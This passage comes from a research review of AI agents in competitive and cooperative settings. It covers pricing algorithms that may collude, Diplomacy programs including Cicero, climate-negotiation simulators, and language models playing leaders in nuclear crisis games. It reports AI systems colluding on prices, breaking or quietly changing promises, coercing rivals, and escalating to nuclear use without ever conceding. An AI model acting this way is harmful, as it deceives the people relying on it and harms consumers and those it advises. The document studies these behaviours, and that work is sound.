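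Such an agreement can run through a shared supplier. In a *hub-and-spoke* arrangement, a third party coordinates competitors who never speak to one another. In more than 20 American lawsuits against RealPage in 2022 and 2023, tenants claimed that its software for recommending rents let landlords coordinate on higher rents. A similar lawsuit accused hotel operators in Las Vegas of coordinating through pricing software called Rainmaker. These claims don't require the software to have learned to collude by itself. A program that collects private data from competing landlords and recommends a rent to each could coordinate them by following fixed rules.

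Blaming the software may not protect firms either. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a senior US Department of Justice official, who said in 2026 that a company has no serious compliance programme if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works.

Some economists want the law to examine pricing rules directly. An authority could inspect a program's responses, unlike a manager's intentions, by running the software in a simulated market and cutting a competitor's price. Clark and Ershov suggest flagging software that punishes price cuts in order to keep prices high.

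The dispute over Q-learning shows how such a test could go wrong. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's sellers would have failed it, even though they also responded to price increases and could not deter a well-planned deviation. Other software might pass while overcharging customers. *Learning to Charge More* proves that high prices can persist without punishment, and *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) shows that this can happen with broad families of reasonable algorithms. An authority could add tests with unfamiliar competitors, forced price increases and calculations of the most profitable deviation, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did.

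Language models would be harder to test, because their behaviour depends on the instructions and market history they receive. An authority would have to test the model together with the firm's instructions, and repeat the test when either changed. Banning certain instructions would do little to keep prices down, since Fish and colleagues' sellers raised prices when told only to pursue long-run profit, which most firms want from a pricing manager.

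## Diplomacy: from poker methods to alliances among seven players

Poker's rules forbid players to team up, but players of the board game Diplomacy need allies to do well. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers at Facebook (later Meta) applied methods from poker research to Diplomacy. They included Noam Brown, who had built the poker program Pluribus with Sandholm. Their work directly tests whether algorithms developed for games without alliances still work when players need one another.

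### Why rivals need allies

Seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain a *supply centre*. Players start with three or four centres and one army or fleet for each, and a player who gets 18 centres wins outright. On every turn, the players write secret orders for their units and reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move, carry an army across water, or support another unit, including another player's. Units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province fails without support. A support order must name the exact move that the other unit makes.

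Experienced players often work together to stop anyone from reaching 18 centres, and then agree on a draw. Under a common scoring system, a player with C centres gets C² divided by the sum of the squares of all seven players' centre counts. The seven scores add up to 100%, so an average player gets 14.3%.

The fixed total makes Diplomacy formally a zero-sum game, but any two players can still gain together. Suppose six players have five centres each and the seventh has four. Each player with five centres scores 25/166, or 15%. If two of these players each take two centres from a third, their scores both rise to 49/190, or 26%, and their victim's falls below 1%. MacQueen and Wright's two raiders gained in the same way. Each ally may later do better still by attacking the other, so the game has mixed motives throughout.

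In the full game, players negotiate privately before each turn. Researchers began with a version called *no-press*, in which players send no messages and can signal their intentions only through their orders.

### Search on top of human play

Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, built a program called SearchBot, which chooses its orders in four steps:

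1. A neural network that imitates human players lists likely orders for all seven powers. It learned from 46,148 games on the website webdiplomacy.net, using only the moves of above-average players.
2. The program estimates what would follow from different combinations of these orders. It plays out two or three more turns with the imitation network moving for everyone, then uses a second estimate, also learned from human games, of the final scores.
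3. It runs regret matching, the rule from poker that favours actions with positive regret, for hundreds or thousands of rounds.
4. It plays its own part of the resulting policy.

The search covers only the current turn, but it raised the new imitation network's score against six copies of an older imitation program from 20.2% to 51.1%. SearchBot then played 116 anonymous games against people on the website and averaged 26.6%, with a standard error of 3.2 points. It ranked 17th of 901 players.

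With seven players, separate calculations could produce incompatible plans. Gray and colleagues tested this by mixing policies from independent runs. The mixtures were about as close to an equilibrium for the turn being played as the policies from a single run. One likely reason is that every run used the same human-like orders and the same forecast of later play, which made it hard for a run to develop its own conventions.

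The researchers also invited the top two finishers from the 2017 world championship to play repeatedly against six copies of SearchBot. The two experts averaged 5.7% over 35 games, compared with 22.5% against six copies of the imitation network. However, a program trained to exploit a faster, weaker copy of SearchBot scored at least 42% against that copy. The experts' low score is good evidence that people would struggle to exploit SearchBot, but a program trained to do so might succeed, as one did against the Go program KataGo.

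### Learning without human games

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, removed the human data. Their program, DORA, learns the value of each position, V(s), entirely from self-play:

V(s) ← (1 − α) V(s) + α [r + γ Σ σ(a) V(s′)]

This resembles Q-learning, but averages over equilibrium play instead of taking the best action. Here a is a combination of all the players' orders, σ(a) is its probability in an approximate equilibrium for the current turn, and s′ is the position that follows. Regret matching again finds the equilibrium.

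Finding good orders is hard because a player often has more than 10²⁰ combinations to choose from. In one position, only two of Austria's combinations would dislodge a strong French unit, and a random choice would find one of them about once in a million tries. DORA therefore makes small changes to orders that already work well and keeps any change that improves the result enough.

The researchers first tested this in a popular two-player version, France against Austria, which has the same map and rules. DORA played 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it beforehand, and scored 78% after a correction for luck. In the seven-player game, the results depended on who else was playing.

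| One copy of | Among six copies of | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 3.2% or 7.5% |
| Version started from human play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Version started from human play | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA scored below average among the SearchBots, but SearchBot did far worse among the DORAs, so DORA was not simply a weak player. Two DORAs from separate training runs also played poorly with each other, much like the Hanabi agents in cross-play. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that two allies have to agree on which unit attacks and which supports. Either arrangement can be stable, but an agent that learned one will fail among players who use the other.

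Comparing two-player and seven-player Diplomacy gives unusually clean evidence about the effect of the number of players, because the board, the orders and the algorithm stayed almost the same. Self-play without human data produced a champion in the two-player game, but with seven players it produced an agent that was strong mainly among copies of itself. The version that started from human games used the same kind of learning and did very well among the SearchBots, so the starting point affected which conventions the agent learned.

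### Staying close to human habits

Starting from human play does not stop a program from drifting away from it. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, therefore added a penalty for unusual play. Under their method, piKL, player i looks for the policy πᵢ that maximises

uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ D(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

Here uᵢ is the player's expected score, and π₋ᵢ is the other players' policies. The human policy, τᵢ, comes from an imitation network. D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the sum over all actions of πᵢ(a) log[πᵢ(a)/τᵢ(a)]. It is 0 when the two policies are the same and grows as they differ more. The weight λ sets how strongly the objective penalizes departures from the human policy.

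If the expected score of each action, Q(a), is fixed, the best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to τᵢ(a) exp[Q(a)/λ]. Suppose a player has two possible orders, and people nearly always choose the one with the lower expected score.

| | Usual order | Unusual order |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Human policy | 90% | 10% |
| piKL with λ = 0.1 | 85% | 15% |
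| piKL with λ = 0.01 | 6% | 94% |

Always choosing the unusual order gives a divergence of log 10, or about 2.3. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.23, far more than the 0.05 the player could gain, so the policy barely changes. With λ at 0.01, the penalty is 0.023, and the policy nearly always chooses the unusual order. An order that people never give keeps a probability of zero whatever the value of λ.

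In no-press Diplomacy, piKL with λ at 0.1 predicted human orders about as well as pure imitation did, and it scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of the imitation network. With λ at 0.001, which only slightly penalizes departures from the imitation policy, it scored about 5% more than search without the penalty and also predicted human orders better. DORA's most probable order matched the human choice only 29% of the time.

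In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) put piKL inside DORA's self-play to train a program called Diplodocus. During planning, it draws a random value of λ for each player, so some simulated players keep to human habits and others mostly pursue points. Diplodocus itself nearly always uses a very low λ, so it can choose a strong reply to human-like players without playing exactly like them, much as Carroll and colleagues' Overcooked agent did after training with a human model.

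The researchers ran a 200-game tournament with 62 people, ranging from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was present but not which player it was. Four programs played 50 games each. The researchers also tested more programs in a mixed pool, with all seven players drawn at random.

| Program | Use of human games | Score in the pool | Score with people |
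|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | Imitation and search | 7% | Not in tournament |
| DORA | None | 13% | 13% |
| BRBot | Best reply to imitated players | 18% | 23% |
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with piKL | 28% | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with piKL | 29% | 26% |

Even without human data, DORA did about as well as an average participant. Both versions of Diplodocus scored about twice as much. They ranked first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games, on a rating that adjusts for the strength of each player's opponents.

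The standard errors are about four points, so the tournament cannot show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or even better than BRBot. The pool separates the programs more clearly. It also helps compare Diplodocus with SearchBot, whose earlier score of 26.6% against humans looks equal to Diplodocus's but came from different players and mostly from a different way of scoring draws.

Three experts judged anonymised records of the tournament games. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program and a version of Diplodocus as the program they would most like to cooperate with.

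Regret minimisation thus transferred from poker to Diplomacy, but unlike in poker, it needed a model of human conventions to work well with people.

### Cicero and the question of honesty

Players in the full game also make promises, which nobody can enforce. In 2022, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, introduced Cicero, which combines a planner of the piKL kind with a language model:

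1. Cicero predicts what every player will do from the board and the conversations so far.
2. The planner uses these predictions to choose orders for Cicero itself.
3. The language model writes messages that fit the planned orders, such as a request for support.
4. As replies arrive, Cicero updates its predictions and may change its plan.

Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league. Its average score was more than twice that of the human players, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

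Cicero's design limits lies about its next move. When it tells Germany its plan, the language model bases the message on the move the planner has chosen. But the planner may choose a different move before the turn ends, and Cicero need not tell Germany. If Germany relied on the message, it is then as badly off as if the message had been a lie from the start.

Whether this counts as deception depends on the definition. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) count an unannounced change of plan as deceptive even without intent to mislead, because the other player acts on a false belief. A definition that requires intent would exclude many of these cases. They also quote the *Washington Post*'s description of Cicero as "adept at negotiation and trickery" and set out to test such claims.

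### What Cicero's messages achieved

Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the remaining places. Unlike in the league, the human players knew they were facing a program. They entered their planned orders before each round of talks, so the researchers could see whether the talks changed those plans. They also marked each lie they sent and each message they received that they believed was a lie.

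A copy of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Copies of the program held 99 of the 168 places, so they would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally skilled. Cicero was also clearly ahead in territory. For example, it finished with an average of 7.9 centres as Austria, compared with 1.0 for people, though the two were nearly equal as Italy.

To compare words with actions, the researchers trained a program to turn messages into the orders they mentioned. They counted a *broken commitment* when a player said it would give an order and then didn't. They counted *persuasion* as successful when a player followed a suggestion that wasn't in its original plan.

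| Sender and receiver | Messages with a broken commitment | Persuasion attempts that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% |

By this measure, Cicero broke its word less often than people did and was only about half as persuasive. But people suspected it more, marking 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. Their suspicions were unreliable, since only five of the 162 messages they distrusted from other people were among the 45 that the senders had admitted were lies.

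The figures for persuasion are fairly reliable, since about four in five of the cases the software flagged were real. The figures for broken commitments are much less reliable, because only about half of the flagged cases were real and the software could not detect a false promise of a general alliance. Cicero also sent nearly twice as many messages per player as people did, which lowers any rate per message. The study therefore doesn't show that Cicero was more honest than people, although it gives little support to the idea that Cicero won by being better at deception.

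People also lied more to Cicero than to each other, admitting to 273 lies to the program and 45 to other people. That is about 5.3 lies per 100 messages sent to Cicero and 2.0 per 100 sent to people. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people expected a program not to hold grudges. If so, players may be more likely to betray a player that seems unable to resent it.

A separate experiment tested how much Cicero gains from talking. In 180 games among seven copies of Cicero, three could send messages and four could not. The three sent ordinary English, only statements about moves, or random messages from old games. The best kind of communication added 0.2 centres compared with random messages, and the range of uncertainty included zero. By comparison, playing France rather than Russia added 2.8 centres.

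This suggests that Cicero's strength lies mainly in planning. However, copies of one program may already predict one another well enough to coordinate without messages. Silence might hurt Cicero more in games with people, who could take it as hostile. Removing Cicero's messages in those games would better test what the messages contribute there.

### Language models as players

Later systems rely more heavily on language models. *DipLLM* (2025) fine-tunes one to play the no-press game, choosing orders unit by unit to avoid searching through every combination. The paper's evaluation puts one agent among six copies of an opponent such as Cicero. DORA's results showed that success in this kind of test depends on the conventions the six copies follow, so a program can do well without being a good partner for people.

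*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) provides software that lets any language model play the full game without special training. The model receives a description of the board and keeps a private diary. After each round of talks, it rates every other power on a scale from enemy to ally, lists the moves it has agreed to, and records whether it intends to carry them out.

These private statements could help settle disputes like the one about Cicero. If a model promises support while writing that it plans to attack, the promise was false when it was made. If the private plan changes only later, the model broke a promise it may have meant to keep. But a written plan may not cause the orders that follow. Researchers could test this by editing the diary, as Fish and colleagues did with their pricing agents' plans.

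In one of the paper's case studies, Kimi-K2, playing France, placed its units where they threatened the territory of Italy, played by Devstral-Small, and used this position to coerce Italy in negotiations. A count of agreements would include Italy's consent as cooperation, so it is important to also record what each side would have faced if it had refused.

*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) uses a language model to label the tactics in players' messages, such as reassuring another player or discussing a planned move, and then relates them to success in the game. It also cites work in which changing the prompt turned language models from cooperative to adversarial negotiators without retraining. A model's behavior in one Diplomacy experiment may therefore reflect its instructions as much as any lasting tendency.

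### From the board to states

Diplomacy resembles relations between states in that no court can make a player keep a promise. People and programs still regularly form useful alliances, which shows that cooperation can arise without enforcement when the partners need each other against someone else. This may help explain wartime coalitions.

Diplomacy is a much weaker guide to cooperation on trade, disease surveillance or a shared climate, because its number of supply centres is fixed at 34. An alliance can gain territory only by leaving less for the other players. Governments that prepare together for a pandemic can all be better off, and skill in dividing a fixed total may not help them agree to do so.

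Betrayal also has fewer lasting consequences in the game than between states. A game ends after a few hours or weeks, and in an anonymous league the players carry no reputation into the next one. A state that deceives a neighbour has to deal with it for decades afterwards. States can also set up inspections, joint command structures and organisations that outlast any one government. Diplomacy has none of these, nor the mediators and binding contracts that Tewolde and colleagues found most effective among language models. Frequent betrayal in the game is therefore weak evidence that states, or programs advising them, would behave the same way.

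The methods would be hard to apply to foreign policy. Diplodocus could practise because the rules determine the exact result of every set of orders, and it could learn human habits because people had played tens of thousands of games on the same map. A foreign ministry has no such simulator and only a small number of comparable past crises to learn from. A planner trained in an invented world, without records of how governments behave, would risk repeating DORA's mistake and learning conventions that no other government shares.

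## Simulated climate agreements and military crises

Unlike an alliance in Diplomacy, a climate treaty can leave every country better off, but each country pays for its own emissions cuts while all of them share the benefit. Since 2022, researchers have used learning agents to simulate negotiations over such treaties. Others have had language models play national leaders in a simulated nuclear crisis. In both kinds of study, it matters how much of the result comes from the agents rather than from rules the researchers wrote.

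### A simulated world of 27 regions

Zhang, Williams and colleagues introduced the simulator RICE-N in *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (2022). It adds learning agents and negotiation to RICE, an older model by the economist William Nordhaus that links regional economies to the climate. By default, RICE-N has 27 regions with one agent each, and a run covers 100 years in five-year steps. At each step, a region decides how much to save, cut emissions and trade, and what tariffs to charge on imports.

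Marjou, Braud and Fromentoux (2023), in *Exploring Global Climate Cooperation through AI*, set out the main equations. A region's output is

Y = A Kˢ L¹⁻ˢ × (1 − m) / (1 + a₁T + a₂Tᵇ)

A is the level of technology, K is capital, L is labour, m is the share of output spent on cutting emissions, and T is global warming. The other letters are constants. Saving increases K, which raises later output but leaves less to consume now. An agent's reward depends on its region's population and consumption, so the agent benefits from a cooler climate only through its region's economy.

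This makes emissions a social dilemma. Suppose a region spends 2% of its output on cutting emissions, and the reduced warming raises every region's output by 0.2%. That region ends up about 1.8% worse off. But if all 27 regions are the same size, their combined gain is 27 × 0.2 = 5.4% of one region's output, well above the 2% cost.

The regions can negotiate before they act. Under the default protocol, each region offers every other region a deal in which it promises one level of cuts and asks for another, and the other region accepts or refuses. Wozny, Renting and colleagues (2023), in *AI4GCC-Team -- Below Sea Level*, proposed an alternative called Basic Club for an open competition built around RICE-N:

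1. Every five years, regions propose levels of cuts and accept or refuse one another's proposals.
2. Each region must then cut its emissions by at least the highest level it has accepted. Regions with the same commitment form a club.
3. Club members charge a minimum tariff on goods from regions that cut less. For example, a club at level 9 charges a region at level 7 a tariff of at least 3.
4. Members also limit their tariffs on regions that cut as much as they do or more. A club at level 6 charges a region at level 8 at most 2.

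The tariffs are meant to make staying out of the club expensive. The table shows the warming in simulations with and without negotiation.

| Study | Negotiation | Warming over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Marjou and colleagues | None | 5.8 °C |
| Marjou and colleagues | Default protocol | 3.0 °C |
| Wozny and colleagues | None | 4.43 °C |
| Wozny and colleagues | Basic Club, regions may defect | 3.20 °C |
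| Wozny and colleagues | Basic Club, binding | 2.09 °C |

Negotiation reduced warming in both studies. However, their temperatures without negotiation differ by about 1.4 °C even though both used RICE-N, so these temperatures cannot be used as forecasts.

The competition asked for protocols that would limit warming without reducing economic output too much. Team Ravenclaw let pairs of regions negotiate over savings as well as emissions, which led to 2.39 °C of warming and an output of 8,642 in the simulator's units. Another of the team's versions, which used fixed groups of regions, led to similar warming (2.34 °C) but less than half the output (3,610). *Explore the possibility of advancing climate negotiations* (Dai, 2023) grouped regions by existing trade organisations.

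Another entry, *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments (Track 2)* (2023), made the promises conditional. A country might pledge to cut emissions by 10% if the others average at least 10%, and by 20% if they average at least 20%. Such a pledge takes effect only once enough others have joined, like the American states' pledges on the national popular vote.

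Zhang, Williams and colleagues (2025), in the later conference version of *AI for Global Climate Cooperation*, found that the default protocol and Basic Club both greatly reduced warming for a small loss of production, and divided the costs more equitably than without negotiation. A more equitable division can still burden poorer regions. When Wozny and colleagues ran the version of Basic Club with defection 40 times, regions with less advanced technology tended to pay more for their cuts (a correlation of −0.4).

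### Learning or enforcement?

RICE-N's design starts from the fact that no central authority can make states keep a climate agreement. However, the simulator enforces agreements by preventing a region from choosing a lower level of cuts than it has accepted.

Wozny and colleagues' binding version of Basic Club reduced warming by 2.34 °C, but their version that allowed defection reduced it by only 1.23 °C. Nearly half of the benefit therefore depended on regions being unable to defect. Tariffs may not explain the rest, because Wozny and colleagues report that RICE-N's sanctions did not affect rewards as expected.

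In Marjou and colleagues' simulations, negotiation lowered the regions' total reward from 165.5 to 152.9. No region gained, and one lost about a quarter of its reward. The researchers could not explain why agents trained to maximise reward reached agreements that gave them less of it.

The binding rule may partly explain the cooler climate, because it commits regions to proposals they accept by accident. Suppose there are ten possible levels of cuts, and an untrained region receives 26 random proposals and accepts half of them. The chance that it accepts at least one proposal for the highest level is 1 − 0.95²⁶, or about 74%, and one acceptance is enough to bind it. Agents can learn to refuse more often, but they continue to explore during training, so they still accept some proposals by accident.

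Perhaps the agreements were worthwhile and the simulator undervalued them. Wozny and colleagues doubt that RICE-N realistically estimates the economic damage from an extra degree of warming. Marjou and colleagues point out that it applies the same damage formula to every region, although warming will hurt some countries far more than others.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira, 2026) tested the effect of enforcement by varying the penalty for breaking an agreement. Each year from 2016 to 2085, four identical countries proposed deals about methane, accepted or refused them, and then set their climate policies. A country that fell short of its highest commitment incurred the penalty.

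The researchers first checked that the countries faced a social dilemma. When all four made the same fixed effort, each scored −21.78. When one reduced its effort, its score rose to −21.69, while each of the others' scores fell to −21.87. The next table gives the range of results from three training runs for each penalty.

| Penalty | Total reward | Peak warming (°C) | Highest average commitment |
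|---|---|---|---|
| None | −89.50 to −88.15 | 1.54–1.56 | Not reported |
| Low | −85.86 to −85.10 | 1.47–1.48 | 0.68 |
| Medium | −85.57 to −85.25 | 1.47 | 0.83 |
| High | −88.53 to −85.71 | 1.47–1.48 | 0.32 |

Without a penalty for breaking promises, the learning agents still free-rode and did worse than the fixed policy of equal effort, which scored −87.12 in total. With a low penalty, they did better than equal effort, although they broke 5 to 15 of 69 promises. With a medium penalty, they broke none. With a high penalty, countries avoided ambitious promises, and the total reward fell in at least one run.

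One likely reason is that a heavy penalty can outweigh the benefit of a deal even for a country that breaks it only by accident. Suppose a deal is worth 0.3 to a country that unintentionally falls short of its commitments 5% of the time. A penalty of 2 reduces its payoff by 0.1 on average, so it should accept. A penalty of 10 reduces its payoff by 0.5, so it should refuse. Learning agents fall short because they explore, and governments may do so because of a recession or an election.

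Moll-Elsborg and colleagues describe the result as a trade-off between enforcement and participation. The evidence that enforcement helps is the stronger part, since all three penalties improved on the results without one. The high penalty discouraged ambitious promises, but peak warming was about as low as under the medium penalty, so this did not noticeably harm the climate in this model. The researchers present their work as a way to test the design of agreements, not as a prediction of what countries will do.

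Even here, the software imposes the penalty, so nobody loses anything by enforcing it. Real states would have to punish each other, and a trade sanction also hurts the country that imposes it. Each state may therefore prefer to leave the punishing to others, which is another social dilemma. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues note that the Paris Agreement relies on transparency, reputation and reciprocity instead of central sanctions.

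Some climate models leave out conflict among regions. *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) acknowledges that its model assumes regions cooperate, and that the drastic early cuts it recommends are infeasible.

### When both sides want a fair deal

Two states can fail to agree even if neither wants to free-ride. Suppose two regions, North and South, must together cut emissions by 100 million tonnes. Each region gains 100 if they reach the target, and loses 1 for every million tonnes it cuts. North has 80% of their combined income and produced 60% of their past emissions.

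If they divide the work by income, North cuts 80 and South cuts 20. If they divide it by past emissions, North cuts 60 and South cuts 40. The treaty takes effect only if both propose the same rule. North's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | South proposes income | South proposes past emissions |
|---|---|---|
| **North proposes income** | 20, 80 | 0, 0 |
| **North proposes past emissions** | 0, 0 | 40, 60 |

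Both regions are better off under either treaty than under none. But if North insists on the treaty based on past emissions and South on the one based on income, they offer cuts of 60 and 20, miss the target and get nothing. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, named this problem *normative disagreement*. The parties want to cooperate, but they have different principles for choosing among possible agreements.

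A neutral standard of fairness might not settle the matter. In an example from Stastny and colleagues, two players can agree on payoffs of 4 and 1 or on payoffs of 2 and 2. The first agreement has the higher total, while the second is better for the worse-off player. Under a third standard, which multiplies the two payoffs, tossing a coin between the agreements is best, because the average payoffs are then 3 and 1.5 and their product is 4.5 instead of 4. If the two agreements instead gave payoffs of 3 and 2 or 2 and 3, the coin toss would be best under all impartial standards.

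The researchers trained agents with LOLA and with a method that cooperates until it detects a defection and then punishes. In two games with one obvious way to cooperate, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that had trained separately usually cooperated. In unequal bargaining games, these agents' scores dropped a little when they followed the same principle and sharply when they followed different ones. In one game, the punishing agents treated some of a partner's fair behaviour as defection. North would make the same mistake if it saw South cut 20 instead of 40 and retaliated as if South were a free rider.

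Stastny and colleagues' remedy is to give each agent a list of acceptable principles. If an agent notices its partner following another principle on the list, it picks again from the list instead of punishing the partner. This greatly improved cooperation when the two agents' lists overlapped, but it also left flexible agents open to exploitation. If North accepts either rule and South accepts only income, they will settle on income, and North will get 20 instead of 40. North still does better than it would without a treaty, but both regions have a reason to appear inflexible.

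The climate simulations avoid much of this difficulty. Their agents train together, so they can settle on shared habits, as the Hanabi agents did with their training partners. The countries simulated by Moll-Elsborg and colleagues are also identical, which makes an equal split the obvious choice. Real governments differ in income, past emissions and exposure to warming, and their negotiators have not trained together. Governments may also misjudge or conceal what an agreement is worth to them, whereas Stastny and colleagues' agents knew each other's rewards. Agreement among real states is therefore probably harder than these simulations suggest, even with good enforcement.

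### Language models as national leaders

In a military crisis, two states may want different outcomes but still share an interest in avoiding nuclear war. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) found that several language models, which are now old, tended to escalate in simplified conflicts.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran longer simulations with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two fictional nuclear powers in seven kinds of crisis, such as a threat to an ally or a contest over resources. On every turn:

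1. Each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next action.
2. It chose a public signal of what it intended and a private action, which did not have to match.
3. The simulator revealed both sides' actions at the same time. Occasionally it replaced an action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the side that had the accident knew.

The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games. The only exception appears to be the game GPT-5.2 played against itself, which lasted 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. The table gives the share of each model's games in which the model reached a given level.

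| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These figures include accidents, which occurred in 86% of games, so the models may have chosen to use tactical weapons somewhat less often than the table suggests. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because the simulator escalated a less extreme nuclear action it had chosen. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

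No model ever chose any of the eight actions, out of 30, that involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to surrender. The mildest action they used was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. When they de-escalated, they became less violent without giving ground. Nuclear threats seldom worked, since opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions.

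GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, usually after showing restraint that its opponents exploited. With a deadline, it won six of eight and escalated much further. Payne suggests that the model's training on human feedback discourages escalation but does not prevent it when defeat is near. He acknowledges that he cannot prove this from outside OpenAI. Each deadline was also tied to a particular scenario, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effects of time pressure and the story.

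### Objections to the crisis simulations

The models may have acted aggressively partly because they were following their instructions. The instructions gave one side's leader a reputation for unpredictability and a high tolerance for risk. Some scenarios also included a warning to the aggressor that the opportunity might not come again, and Claude repeated this phrase when it explained a strategic nuclear threat.

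Payne's evidence suggests that the instructions don't fully explain the models' behaviour. In the scenario about an ally, Claude and Gemini quickly escalated to strategic nuclear threats, while two copies of GPT-5.2 stayed at nuclear signalling for 40 turns. The models therefore respond differently to the same role. This doesn't show how any of them would behave in a neutral role, and Payne ran very few games for each combination of models and scenario.

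The fictional setting also affects which choices are sensible. Every game had a winner, and two ended with a knockout nuclear strike on the final turn. A player that conceded territory moved closer to losing, while a nuclear attack could bring victory. Leaders in a real crisis can exchange concessions, and both sides may regard nuclear war as worse than losing the territory. Payne agrees that the states, capabilities and victory conditions are artificial, but argues that such simulations can still help researchers explore how crises develop if they first compare the models' reasoning with people's.

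Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were also highly sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

Each of Payne's states consisted of a single leader, with no cabinet, legislature or public opinion. Payne compares the volume of the models' reasoning with the recorded discussions of President Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban Missile Crisis. Those advisers could disagree, but a model reasoning alone has nobody to object to its plan. Domestic politics could also make a crisis worse, for example if a leader feared losing office after a concession, so leaving it out does not bias the results in an obvious direction.

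The models also had nothing to lose. Payne suggests that fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev, and that models may lack any part of the nuclear taboo that depends on fear. He adds that the taboo may be weaker among people than it appears, because the historical record contains only crises that ended without nuclear use. This caution is fair, but it does not make the models' behaviour better evidence of what people would do.

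Payne also says that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. The models might still advise the people who make those decisions, and the finding that they never conceded is more relevant to that use than to predicting what governments would do.

### What evidence would policymakers need?

Before governments relied on such simulations to design a treaty or plan for a crisis, researchers would need to provide several kinds of evidence:

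- **Past cases.** A simulation should reproduce events that its designers did not use to build it. The Kyoto Protocol had no sanctions, and Wozny and colleagues report that Canada's emissions ended up 25% above their earlier level and Japan's 14% above. A climate model that predicted near-perfect compliance would fail this test. A crisis model should likewise reproduce cases in which leaders backed down.
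- **Costly enforcement.** States in the simulation should decide for themselves whether to punish a violation, and pay for doing so. They should also be able to leave the agreement.
- **Unequal strangers.** Researchers should pair agents that trained separately, have different costs and hold different views of fairness.
- **Human players.** Experienced officials should play the same scenarios under the same rules. The planners for networks and shared funds had to work with groups of people after training in simulation, and these models need a comparable trial.
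- **Changes to the set-up.** The main findings should survive different wording, neutral descriptions of the leaders, other estimates of climate damage and many more runs. Crisis games should include versions in which both sides can gain from a compromise.
- **Divided governments.** A negotiator might have to get a treaty through a legislature, or a leader might need a general to carry out an order. If adding these people reverses a result, the version with one agent per state is a poor basis for policy.

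## Language-model agents at work: what competitive and cooperative training does

The language models in Payne's crisis games escalated partly because their instructions cast them as risk-taking leaders. Training changes the model itself, so it may affect everything the model does afterwards, whereas instructions apply to one task. Companies now train language models to beat opponents, win customers and do parts of a larger job for other agents. If this behaviour carries over to other tasks, a model that has learned to win may deceive its own users, and one that has learned to serve a team may go along with its teammates when they do something wrong.

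### What models learn from contests

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained language models through self-play on three two-player zero-sum games: noughts and crosses, a three-card form of poker, and a trading game in which the players place different values on resources such as wheat and wood. They then tested the models on mathematics, science and general knowledge.

One model played both sides and wrote out its reasoning before each move. The winner received 1 and the loser −1, and training made the winner's text more likely and the loser's less likely. Because one side may have a built-in advantage, the method subtracted each role's average reward from that role's result. For example, if the first player in noughts and crosses averages 0.4, a win for the first player counts as 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and a win for the second player, who averages −0.4, counts as 1.4. Without this correction,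 the model stopped writing out its reasoning, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

The table gives the average score on eight tests. For comparison, the researchers also trained each model to imitate 25,000 winning games played by a larger model.

| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
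| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

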